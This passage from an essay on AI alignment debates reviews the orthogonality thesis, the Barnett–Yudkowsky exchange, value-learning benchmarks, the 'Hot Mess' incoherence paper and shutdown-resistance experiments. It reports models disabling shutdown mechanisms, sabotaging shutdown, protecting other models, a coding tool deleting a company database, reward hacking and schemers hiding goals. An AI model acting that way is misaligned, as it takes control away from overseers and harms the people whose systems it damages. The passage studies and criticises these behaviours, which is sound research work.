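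Even the full combination wouldn't guarantee that the machine did what its designers intended. Häggström points out that the true morality might be hedonistic utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. If so, a superintelligence that acted morally might have to convert all available matter, including its designers and the rest of us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

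### The charge of using two notions of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object to how the wider case for worrying about AI uses the orthogonality thesis. They reconstruct that case as an argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

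They accept both premises but think the conclusion doesn't follow, because "intelligence" changes its meaning from one premise to the other. The machine that escapes our control has general intelligence, like ours but greater, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may realise that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. The orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal.

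Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear AI suppose that this machine could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They don't suppose it could realise that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why the machine should be capable of the first kind of insight but not the second.

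Häggström replies that the machine can think about promises as well as we can. But considering a claim is different from accepting it, he argues, and intelligence also helps an agent reject false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. He adds that for a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" means winning fewer games, so the claim that killing everyone has negative utility would be false if the number of wins stayed the same. This argument seems hasty, because the machine could surely understand the words as people use them.

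His other answer doesn't have this problem. Even if the machine agrees that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, or would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, it can respond "Yes, but so what", because it is trying to win at Go.

Reflecting on its goal may not help a machine either, because, as one of Loosemore's commenters argued, it has to judge that goal by some goal. Häggström's example is a paperclip-making machine that considers preserving ecosystems instead and finds that this would normally mean fewer paperclips. He allows for exceptions. The machine would agree to change its goal if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip in sight but offered to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> in return for the change. Häggström admits that his reasoning is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of this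 kind.

Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. This shows that a general intelligence *can* do so, but their charge holds only if any general intelligence would do so and would end up with goals that are safe for us. They also observe that people often reflect when their goals conflict and they must decide which matters more. A machine with many competing goals might well do the same, and it could revise its goals more readily than a machine with only one. The paperclip machine is therefore a rather special case, but still a possible one. Müller and Cannon agree that very capable instrumental AI could do serious damage if people design or use it badly.

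### Disobeying an instruction and obeying bad code

"Knows but doesn't care" can describe a machine that understands an instruction but disregards it because it is pursuing something else, or a machine that pursues exactly the badly written goal built into it. Bensinger's title suggests disobedience, but most of his essay concerns a machine that faithfully follows the flawed criteria in its seed. Readers have argued about which he meant.

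The verb "tell" causes some of the confusion, because people use it both for talking to a machine and for programming it. Speech is input, like a camera image, and the program determines what the machine does with it. Someone might ask a paperclip machine to make paperclips "in the way that I mean". The request will work if the designers built the machine to act on what speakers mean. Otherwise, it only gives the machine information about the speaker.

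The two kinds of failure need different repairs. If a machine pursues a specified goal that differs from the intended one, a better specification would solve the problem. But the specification may already be fine when a machine disregards a clear instruction. Rewording it will achieve little, and developers need to change the goal the system pursues.

A badly written goal used in training can cause a model to disregard good instructions later. OpenAI's goblin reward was such a goal, and a model trained on it might mention goblins even when a user asked it not to.

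Neither machine is the bumbling genie, who grants a wish badly because it doesn't understand what was meant. Evidence that an AI interprets requests well is evidence only that it isn't a bumbling genie. This is partly why people later drew such different lessons from the skill of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023.

### From a possible machine to a likely one

One possible counterexample is enough to refute the claim that any sufficiently intelligent machine would do what we meant. The paperclip machine is one, unless something like Häggström's tall order is true. Understanding a goal therefore doesn't guarantee pursuing it. But we can't infer from this how many of the machines that people actually build will resemble it.

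In a footnote to his 2012 paper, Bostrom similarly notes that the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) also warns that the possibility of building something is no reason to expect that we will, but it argues that training on text can produce dangerous goals.

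*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic, because the scenario assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence includes values from the start. This is probably true of animals, but those values needn't be ours. A wolf's intelligence, for example, serves the wolf's needs even when that harms sheep.

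Following a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, Häggström pictures a machine's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the machine reflects. Under the orthogonality thesis the goal could settle almost anywhere, and under the tall order it could settle in only one place. If the truth is in between, developers would have less freedom to choose a goal and would need to start the machine close enough to a good one.

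Bensinger gives some reasons to think the gap is likely. Being smarter helps with nearly every goal, while being friendly helps with very few. Reality also corrects a machine's beliefs, because false ones lead to failed predictions, but it doesn't correct its values in the same way. This asymmetry seems to me to hold only partly for trained systems, since developers can correct their behaviour by scoring it.

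 Their scores are less dependable than reality, as the goblins showed, but they are still a form of correction.

His argument also assumes that developers fix the goal before the machine understands anything, but they could let it learn first and give it a goal afterwards. This would still be risky if the learner were an agent told to study the world without affecting it. Someone would have to define "affecting", and the machine might decide to kill everyone now to prevent larger disturbances later. But a system that only fits a model to data has no plans to carry out while it learns.

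Language models are fairly close to this, because pre-training on human text comes before the post-training that turns them into assistants. The system has some idea what people mean by happiness without its developers having to define it in terms of memory contents. The developers still have to get the system to act on what it knows, and Bensinger is right that knowledge alone isn't enough for this. But his argument is no reason to think they will usually fail.

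## Whether language models' grasp of human intentions makes the right motives easier to train

GPT-4 users found in 2023 that it usually did what they meant, even when they worded a request badly. That year the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this should make MIRI's writers more hopeful. He agreed with them that knowing what people want is different from wanting it. But he thought they had also expected trouble at an earlier step, and that language models had made that step much easier.

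### From understanding to a function that people can use

The earlier step is to produce a function that rates how good any outcome is, about as accurately as an ordinary person would. Barnett distinguished such a function from a system that merely understands human values, which might lie about them or stay silent and so be no use to a programmer. He also distinguished it from a system that acts on human values, because a programmer with a good function would still have to get a machine to pursue the outcomes the function rates highly.

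Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to being such a function because it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and people could see those answers. He expected that developers could show a successor almost any outcome, in text or pictures, and get a judgement about as good as a person's. The user of Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump had only a photograph and a measure of distance to work with, whereas GPT-4 could have distinguished rescuing the user's mother from throwing her into the sky.

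Barnett cited a 2017 talk by MIRI researcher Nate Soares as evidence that MIRI had expected this step to be hard. Soares used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse gets a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. In an early abstract from *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares similarly warned that a superintelligent machine will act as programmed, and that the program may fit human intentions poorly. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail as the broom did.

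His claim was narrower than many readers assumed. He said explicitly that MIRI had never expected advanced AI to misunderstand human values, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about them. He also thought getting a system to care was still unsolved and probably the hard part.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares replied

Yudkowsky answered that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. His point about the complexity of wishes concerned what an AI prefers, and he said good predictions are necessary but not enough to give it the right preferences. He compared GPT-4's skill at such predictions to smooth ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might well contain them if anyone could build it, but better bearings shouldn't make anyone much more hopeful about the machine.

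Barnett complained that Yudkowsky was arguing against a stereotype, and the complaint seems fair, since Barnett had said he did not hold the view that Yudkowsky attacked. The comparison to perpetual motion also assumes that giving an AI the right motives is impossible, so that no component brings it closer. If it is merely difficult, having a component that developers would otherwise have had to build is some help.

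Soares had a different objection. GPT-4 can work out that someone should call an ambulance if Alice is in labour and the car that should take her to hospital has a flat tyre, but Soares said that everyday questions like this were never the hard part of choosing a goal. The hard part, he said, is finding a goal that stays good when a very powerful system pursues it as hard as it can. He put the whole job of choosing the goal at less than 20% of the problem. In his view, most of the rest is being able to aim an AI at any chosen goal at all.

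Barnett replied that if ordinary people can pick out goals of that kind, GPT-4 nearly can too. Soares denied that ordinary people can, at least directly. He thought sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by having the AI work out what humanity would endorse. But he expected worse results from replacing real people with a language model's picture of a person, because small errors about how people reflect could grow into large differences in the conclusions they reach.

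Other participants argued about how much a usable function would help. One summarized Barnett's side as saying that programmers no longer have to write down human values, because a short piece of code can query GPT about what is good. A critic replied that a short piece of code can also dial a random phone number and get an answer from whoever picks up, which nobody considers progress on alignment. A defender of Barnett's view thought this comparison was unfair, because the person on the phone would lack context and be slower and less intelligent than the machine, whereas a language model built into the machine could share its information and keep up with it. The defender is right about the quality of the advice, but the advice helps only if something makes the machine act on it.

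### Two meanings of "human values"

One commenter concluded that the two sides of the exchange meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most of the commenters meant what people say when asked what they value or what they would do in some situation, while MIRI meant what people would want after ideal reflection, with more knowledge and more time to argue. GPT-4 or a random person could supply answers of the first kind. Working out the second kind would require new moral ideas, and the commenter thought finding them was about as difficult as making new scientific discoveries. The commenter also wasn't sure that the second kind is a coherent notion.

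A language model trained only on texts from a society that accepted slavery might report that society's values very accurately. It would be much less likely to report what the same people would have concluded about slavery after hearing the slaves' side and thinking for a century.

Barnett accepted some of this diagnosis, but he pointed out that Yudkowsky had also written about a more modest project, an AI that carries out one limited task. An AI that cures cancer without killing the patients has to predict which side effects people would mind, and everyday values cover most of those. Yudkowsky had still said that such a task would be difficult to describe to an AI. He had also said elsewhere that his pessimism didn't depend on a demand for perfect values, because he doubted that current methods could even produce a powerful AI that reliably wouldn't kill everyone. Ordinary people know that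 they don't want that outcome, and GPT-4 can also identify it as one people don't want.

The everyday meaning is enough for much of what developers need in the near future, so Barnett's point holds there, but an AI that would run the world for centuries without correction would need more than that.

### Directing a system at a concept it has already learned

*The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* begins with a public debate in which Mitchell applied her argument about common sense to an AI that is told to fix climate change and gets rid of humans as the source of emissions. The post agrees with Bensinger that understanding isn't enough, but proposes that developers use it by directing a system's motivation at a concept it has already learned, such as human flourishing. They then don't have to define the concept themselves.

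The post describes three ways to do this. The most familiar is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the scores come from a *reward model*. Developers train it on people's comparisons between pairs of answers, and they usually make it out of a language model, so it starts with everything the language model has learned about people. A fairly small number of comparisons can affect behaviour on a huge range of topics, because the comparisons only have to select among concepts that exist already. (The post doesn't consider this method promising on its own.)

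Another way is to build an agent around a language model and write its goals in plain English, including whose wishes to follow. If the agent pursues the goals as stated, it will interpret them using all the context it has learned. But writing a goal down doesn't ensure that the agent will pursue it, because the written goal is only an input.

The researcher Steven Byrnes proposed the most direct way to use a system's grasp of human intentions to train its motives. His proposal is for a future system with a *critic*, a part that estimates how good a situation or plan is. The developers would pause training, get the system to think about human flourishing, and find out which internal units are active. They would then change the critic so that it gives a high value whenever those units are active. The developers don't need to define flourishing, but the active units have to represent flourishing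 and little else. A system told to think about flourishing might also be representing "what my developers want me to think about", and the critic would then give that a high value too.

All of this depends on whether a system can safely learn about human values before developers set its goal. Earlier writers assumed, as in Bensinger's story of the seed, that the goal had to come first, because they expected an AI to improve too quickly and unpredictably to learn safely without one. Deep neural networks have improved fairly predictably, at least below human level. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* infers that developers can probably pause training when a system understands a good deal about human values but isn't yet dangerous, and set its goal then. Progress probably won't stay this predictable once a system directs its own learning. The proposal also gives only a loose initial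 match with human values, which may not survive further learning or situations unlike those in training.

### How exact the motive has to be

Concepts that a model learns early might affect its motives even if developers never deliberately aim at one of them. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that current models have to learn what "helpful", "harmless" and "honest" mean very early, because pre-training data is mostly human writing. This doesn't guarantee the right motives, but he thinks concepts learned so early are more likely to shape what the system pursues. Natural selection didn't have this advantage with humans, who had no concept of genetic fitness until recently.

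Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, though he was speaking only for himself. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods will give AIs a complicated mix of strange drives, and that a superintelligence with such drives would create a world worthless to us. He accepts that pursuing a slightly wrong long-term goal extremely hard would probably lead to such a world, but he disputes that developers need to build anything with a long-term goal of that kind.

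Carlsmith would rather have AIs that follow instructions safely. The most important motive for this is a refusal to go rogue, for instance by deceiving people or trying to take control. The refusal applies to the action itself, whatever the action might achieve later. A cashier may have very odd ideas about an ideal society and still never take money from the till. Similarly, a program that recognises cats may sort pictures in a strange way and fail on images designed to fool it, but still be reliable enough for ordinary use. Carlsmith thinks a refusal to go rogue could also be reliable enough, since it has to hold only on the dangerous opportunities that a system actually encounters.

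Yudkowsky had made a related objection in the exchange with Barnett. He said that the concepts he would most want an AI to value, such as having a low impact and accepting correction, aren't part of everyday life and so aren't in the training text. A commenter replied that people do talk about them. Plenty of ordinary writing describes employees who stop when asked, or who don't knock down a wall to hang a picture, and models probably learn rough versions of these concepts from it. Whether rough versions are good enough depends on how hard the AI will push against them, and Carlsmith and Yudkowsky disagree about that.

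Carlsmith also argues from experience that fairly basic training has produced models that behave well in many situations their training didn't cover. He complains that people who treat each alarming incident as evidence of danger often don't count the many cases without one as evidence against it. The complaint is reasonable, but the cases aren't equally informative, since a model would politely help with a spreadsheet whether it cared about the user or about approval.

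He has serious reservations. An AI that has some long-term goals might look for a harmful plan that its scruples don't quite forbid. Strange motives are also harder to predict, and developers need the refusal to hold the first time a system has a real chance to do great damage. He finds it quite plausible that current models' motives are strange underneath. Relying on such motives in AIs smarter than people seems extremely dangerous to him, and he would want to stop as soon as possible.

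### The intended concept and its neighbours

Barnett's critics could accept nearly everything in these proposals and still doubt that training would attach the motive to the right concept. A model that understands what it means to be honest or to finish a job also understands what sounds honest to a rater and what a finished job looks like. When raters reward good work, they are usually also rewarding work that looks good, so their scores are consistent with both the goal of doing good work and the goal of making work look good.

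In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a written dialogue, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a five-year-old whose parents punish him for trying to steal a cookie. The boy might learn "never steal" or "don't steal if you'll get caught". Alexander suggests that a small child is so bad at judging when he'll get caught that the second rule keeps failing, so he settles on "never steal" and keeps to it as an adult. Yudkowsky replies that the Soviets had similar beliefs about shaping people and failed when they tried to create a new kind of human.

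If Alexander's story is a good guide to AI training, developers have a limited period to set a system's motive. The system must already have the concept of stealing but not yet be good at predicting what its overseers will notice. Language models learn about stealing and about what overseers notice from the same text, so this period may be short or may not exist.

A model with better understanding isn't necessarily more likely to end up with the intended goal, even though that goal becomes easier to represent. One participant in the discussion of Barnett's post explained why. Assume that training tends to find the simplest goal that fits the scores, given what the model already knows, and that each extra bit of information needed to pick out a goal halves its chances. If "what people want" takes 30 bits to pick out and "what raters approve of" takes 20, the approval goal is 2<sup>10</sup>,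 or about a thousand, times as likely. A more knowledgeable model might need only 15 bits for the first goal and 5 for the second, but the difference is still 10 bits, so the odds are the same.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones, but the calculation clarifies what understanding contributes. A system with no concept of what people want can't have that as its goal, so acquiring the concept makes a great difference. Improving an existing concept may make no difference if the system's concepts of similar goals, such as winning approval, improve equally. Training examples can still change the odds when the intended goal and approval favour different answers. If a developer knows that an impressive answer is wrong and gives it a low score, that favours the intended goal, but if the answer fools the rater, the score favours approval.

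Barnett's critics and defenders also disagreed about whether partial success in teaching an AI human values would lead to more. One critic argued that an AI with half of human values has no pressure to acquire the other half, whereas an AI with half of all skills tends to benefit from learning the rest. A defender replied that developers can supply the pressure. For example, a model that has learned never to lie will get a low score when it refuses to mislead a murderer about where his victim is hiding, so the corrections become finer as the model improves. This should work as long as people can recognise the remaining mistakes, but it does not protect against mistakes that look like good work, and observers have reported models that seem to aim at looking successful.

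### Testing which concept a model picks up

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests a simple version of this problem. Suppose a healthcare assistant sees you repeatedly choose doctors who take time to explain your options, and who all happen to specialize in family medicine. The assistant might conclude that you value clear explanations, or that you like family medicine. The benchmark contains thousands of choices with this structure. In a typical case, a user always prefers an AI tool that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The test question is whether the user would choose a harm-avoiding tool that writes informally or a fair one that writes formally.

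The researchers combined values such as justice and loyalty to tradition with superficial features that people had rated as shallow. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and collected nearly 105,000 answers. Always following the value would score 1, always following the superficial feature would score 0, and guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.30, and every model scored below 0.5.

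| Condition | Share of answers that followed the value |
|---|---|
| 4 examples of the user's choices | 0.31 |
| 20 examples | 0.30 |
| 40 examples | 0.30 |
| Model reasons step by step before answering | 0.25 |
| Prompt tells the model to follow the deeper value | 0.33 |

Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall, although the smaller version scored higher in only three of the five pairs. A lack of relevant concepts doesn't seem to be the explanation. *Deep Value Benchmark* reports that when models were told which values the options embodied, they matched them with high accuracy. The models had difficulty inferring from the examples that the value was what mattered. This fits the worry about neighbouring concepts rather well.

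Several things limit what the 0.30 shows. All the examples fitted both explanations, so a model that predicted the user's choice from formality didn't contradict any of them. Real data would usually include some informal tools that the user liked. It's also unclear how well people would do. In one check, they predicted the user's choice correctly 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred. The models are also old. Finally, the examples appeared in the prompt, so the experiment measured what models infer about someone else's preferences and didn't train any motive into them.

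*The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks whether things are going well. Correct code, for example, scores higher on it than corrupted code. The researchers trained 50 models to pick one word over three or four random alternatives, and the preferred word then scored higher on this measure. They trained ten more models to avoid a word, and that word then had the lowest value of all the options in 27.3% of cases, a fairly small rise from 21.9%.

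One of Barnett's defenders asked how anyone knows that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. In these results, preference training also changes how a model internally values its own options, which is some evidence that it changes more than the model's predictions about people. But the same measure tracks confidence, and the models seemed more confident after choosing the preferred word. A high value could therefore mean something like "this is good" or "this will count as correct". The disagreement is about these two concepts, and a word preference can't separate them.

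An experiment with actual values would be more informative. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) trains a separate copy of each model it studies on each of 49 values, using 4,000 pairs of answers in which one answer clearly fits the value better. This lets researchers study how training on a single value affects a model more widely. The pairs come from existing collections, though, and the answer that fits honesty better may also tend to be longer or sound more careful. Researchers could find out which of these the model had learned to pursue by combining this training with Ashkinaze and colleagues' design. They would reward honest answers that also sound careful, then test whether the model prefers a blunt truth or a careful-sounding falsehood.

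## Failures that come from inconsistency or ambiguity and not from a wrong goal

In 2025 an AI coding tool wiped out a software company's database and then apologised. The deletion had no apparent purpose, and ignorance doesn't obviously explain it either, since coding models can usually describe what a deletion command does. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, cite this incident as an example of AI failures that seem random and don't further any goal. They wanted to know how much of AI systems' error is of this kind, and whether the proportion changes as systems become more capable.

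In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), Sohl-Dickstein guessed that entities tend to become less consistent as they become smarter. He observed that people are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet often undermine themselves and change their objectives. If he is right, an AI that pursues a wrong goal with superhuman skill is unlikely.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

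Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. If you ask it many times, you can divide its error into two parts. *Bias* is the distance between its average answer and the correct one. *Variance* is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

error = bias² + variance

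incoherence = variance / error

An incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same error every time. An incoherence close to 1 means the average answer is nearly right and almost all the error comes from variation between runs. Statisticians usually calculate these quantities by training a model several times and comparing the copies. Hägele and colleagues instead ran one trained model repeatedly, and for some tasks also varied the example questions in its prompt.

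Suppose a question has four options, A to D, and A is correct. We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and B is (0, 1, 0, 0). The squared error of an answer is the sum of the squared differences between its numbers and A's, which is 0 for A and 2 for any other option. If two models each answer ten times and choose A twice, both have an average squared error of 1.6.

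The first model chooses B the other eight times. Its average answer is (0.2, 0.8, 0, 0), so its bias² is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. The remaining 0.32 is variance. The second model spreads its wrong answers over B, C and D. Its average is (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2), which gives a bias² of 0.86 and a variance of 0.74.

| Answers in ten runs | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 A, 8 B | 1.28 | 0.32 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
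| 2 A, 3 B, 3 C, 2 D | 0.86 | 0.74 | 1.60 | 0.46 |
| 9 A, 1 B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The first two models are wrong equally often, but the first has more or less settled on B and the second is close to guessing. The third model is much more accurate than either but has the highest incoherence, because its only errors are occasional slips. Incoherence therefore describes the kind of errors a model makes, not their number, so a model can become both more accurate and more incoherent.

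### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. All of these models write out their reasoning before they answer. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge questions, questions about the models' attitudes (for instance, to being disconnected), and SWE-bench, in which a model fixes real software problems and automatic tests check the repaired code. The researchers collected at least 30 answers for nearly every question.

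Their main result is that errors became more incoherent on every type of task as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because difficult questions lead to both long reasoning and erratic answers, so the researchers also compared the longer half of the answers to each question with the shorter half. The longer half was considerably more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

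Model size had a less consistent effect. On easy questions, larger versions of Qwen3 made errors that were less incoherent than those of smaller versions. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally or more incoherent, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. Larger versions were more accurate on both sets of questions.

The other two findings concern ways to reduce incoherence. Raising a model's reasoning budget, a setting that lets it think for longer, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, but the effect was much smaller than the difference between the long and short answers to the same question. Averaging several answers worked better. When the researchers did this with o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. Averaging ten answers from the second model in the table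 would cut its variance from 0.74 to 0.074 but leave its bias² at 0.86. Averaging is also little help to an agent that acts in the world, because actions such as deleting a database can't be averaged.

These findings suggest to me that long reasoning is more a symptom of incoherence than a cause. A model may write more because it is split between two answers. If length itself caused the incoherence, larger reasoning budgets should have made the errors more incoherent, but for most of the models they made them slightly less so.

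### Copying an optimizer

The paper also includes a small experiment about whether a system learns the right goal before or after it becomes good at pursuing goals. A simple program walks downhill in steps of equal length through a four-dimensional valley with a single lowest point. Hägele and colleagues recorded 20,000 of these walks and trained neural networks of different sizes to predict the program's next step. The largest network had about a hundred times as many adjustable connections as the smallest. They then let each network walk by itself from 4,096 starting points.

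In this experiment, bias measures how far the average finishing point is from the bottom of the valley, and variance measures how much the finishing points scatter. Both fell as the networks got larger, but bias fell much faster. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. If the same is true of much larger systems, their remaining errors will tend to look like inconsistent behavior rather than steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

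This is very different from a language model performing a task. The networks copied one program with one goal, so they had no competing goal to learn. They also always took the step they rated most likely, so the scatter came from the different starting points and not from chance.

### Bias is not the same as a wrong motive

Hägele and colleagues introduce bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, but the model that answered B eight times may have a misconception instead. Someone who has learned the wrong formula will make the same mistake every time without wanting to be wrong. The measure can't distinguish this person from one who knows the formula and prefers B.

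RobertM made this point soon after the paper came out, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026). He wrote that bias caused by a lack of ability differs from bias caused by a lack of propensity, meaning a lack of inclination to do what the designers wanted. He thought the smaller networks in the valley experiment clearly had only the first kind. One of the "Hot Mess" researchers replied that this confused him, because a propensity is just a tendency to behave in a certain way, and a lack of ability could cause one. He is right about the word, but the two kinds of bias need different remedies, so anyone repairing a system still needs to know which kind it has.

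High incoherence doesn't rule out a wrong motive either. Suppose that in the table's third row A means doing the job properly and B means sabotaging it. A model that deliberately sabotages one job in ten has an incoherence of 0.90, the same as a model that has an innocent lapse one time in ten. RobertM complained that the paper leaves out schemers, AI systems that hide a wrong goal until they can act on it. The researcher answered that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. But this is true only if the schemer acts on its goal in most of the measured runs, and a careful one might behave well in all of them.

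The tasks also needed known answers, as science questions have, because bias is the distance from the correct answer. An instruction like "run this company well" has no such answer. For attitude questions without fixed options, the researchers could measure how much a model's answers varied but not their bias.

Tasks with fixed answers leave out failures caused by a badly specified training objective. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two gaps, one between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and one between that objective and what the designers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks. Where it isn't, as with OpenAI's goblin reward, they expect it to account for most of the error eventually, because greater capability shrinks variance and the first gap but not the second. They therefore recommend relatively more research on reward hacking and badly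 specified goals. The paper gives no reason to worry less about goals that developers accidentally train into a system, though people may read it that way.

### Arguments about what the results predict

Hägele and colleagues suggest in their summary of the work that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

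RobertM thought the experiments did not support a prediction like this. He also called the paper's abstract selective, because it highlights the settings in which larger models were more incoherent, while in most experiments incoherence stayed the same or fell with size. In Gemma 3, another family of models, incoherence fell with size for four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly for the hardest. The researcher replied that the overall conclusion depends on how much weight each experiment gets. He counted a survey and the valley experiment as robust cases of more intelligent systems being more incoherent.

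The survey in Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 post is weak evidence. It had 15 participants, some of whom ranked people, animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence while others ranked them by coherence. The coherence question asked both how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that an entity can meet one of these criteria without the other. A university, for example, has dozens of aims and could pursue all of them quite efficiently. The safest conclusion about size is the researcher's more modest one, that greater intelligence didn't consistently make errors less incoherent.

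The result about length has held up better, though a few people questioned it. One commenter called it trivial because harder tasks cause more mistakes and mistakes are variance. But mistakes can also be bias. If the first model in the table answered B all ten times, its error would rise from 1.6 to 2 and its incoherence would fall from 0.20 to 0. *Another short critique* raises a more interesting doubt.

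*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that longer reasoning can make more of the answer options seem plausible. That effect would be a property of the questions, not of the models that answered them.

RobertM also asked why anyone should feel reassured by a model with a tiny amount of error, nearly all of it variance. The researcher replied that this would be a much better position, because any unwanted goal would not stay the same between runs or over time. This is a good answer if the danger is a plot that takes months of consistent effort, but it is less reassuring if one bad action is enough to cause the harm, as it was for the company that lost its database.

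Another commenter made the best argument for the paper's relevance. Many people who worry about AI expect a powerful system to have excellent general skills and a wrong goal. Such a system should fail consistently, because it would keep finding the best way to reach the same wrong goal. If the errors of capable systems are mostly scatter, that is some evidence against this picture. The commenter didn't know how strong the evidence was. I think it is fairly weak, since the main models came out in the first half of 2025 and developers have been training their successors to stay on track through much longer tasks. On the point about training, the researcher replied that developers are trying to reduce total error, not change how it divides into bias and variance, so the division could stay as it is.

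He and a colleague accepted some of the criticism. The colleague agreed that the word "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They revised the summary, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence". According to *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, even the new term is too broad, because the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

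### When the instructions conflict

An AI system can also go against people's wishes because their instructions conflict. Suppose a manager tells a new warehouse worker to finish counting the stock tonight, but also says that everyone must leave when the guard locks up at ten. If the worker hides from the guard and keeps counting, the worker may have thought that finishing the count mattered more than leaving on time, even though the manager might suspect a problem with authority.

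In some tests of whether AI models resist being shut down, the model gets a simple task and an instruction to allow a shutdown that would interrupt it. Some models have disabled the shutdown mechanism and carried on working. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) examined one such test, designed by Palisade Research, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers stated in the prompt that complying with the shutdown took priority, the model no longer resisted.

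Clearer instructions haven't worked this well for every model. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, whose behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was and where it appeared. Models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Palisade told models in one prompt that allowing the shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Stricter wording of this kind mostly reduced resistance, but OpenAI's o3 still sabotaged the shutdown in some runs, and the resistance rate for xAI's Grok 4 rose from 93% to 97%.

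Even Gemini's change of behaviour has two possible explanations. The model may not have known which instruction took priority, in which case the new wording supplied the missing information. Or it may have known but leaned towards finishing the task, until a more forceful instruction outweighed that tendency. A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* preferred an explanation of the second kind, in which the model recognises that avoiding shutdown is useful for many goals but doesn't find this compelling enough to override an explicit order.

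The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the new wording was both clearer and more forceful. Researchers could separate the two by stating the order of priority once, in a flat tone, or by repeating the original instruction in capital letters without saying what takes priority. Ambiguity alone doesn't explain Grok 4's behavior well, because its instructions stated the order of priority almost as plainly as possible.

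Related tests also gave mixed results. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found that models almost stopped using sabotage to preserve themselves without wording that stressed the goal, while another team found that models protected other models from shutdown even without such wording.

If ambiguity is the cause, the first thing to fix is the specified goal. But people often give unclear instructions, so how a system handles them also matters. A sensible warehouse worker who wasn't sure what the manager wanted would ask the guard for ten more minutes, or go home and explain in the morning. If a system disables the off switch instead, its designers need to change how it handles unclear instructions as well as the instructions themselves.

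### Stating the right choice and making another

Sometimes a model has clear instructions and works out what to do, but then does something else. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) study this *knowing-doing gap*, which they define as an inability to act effectively on knowledge the model has. They tested language models on tic-tac-toe and on "bandit" problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payouts and has to balance trying new ones against using the best one found so far.

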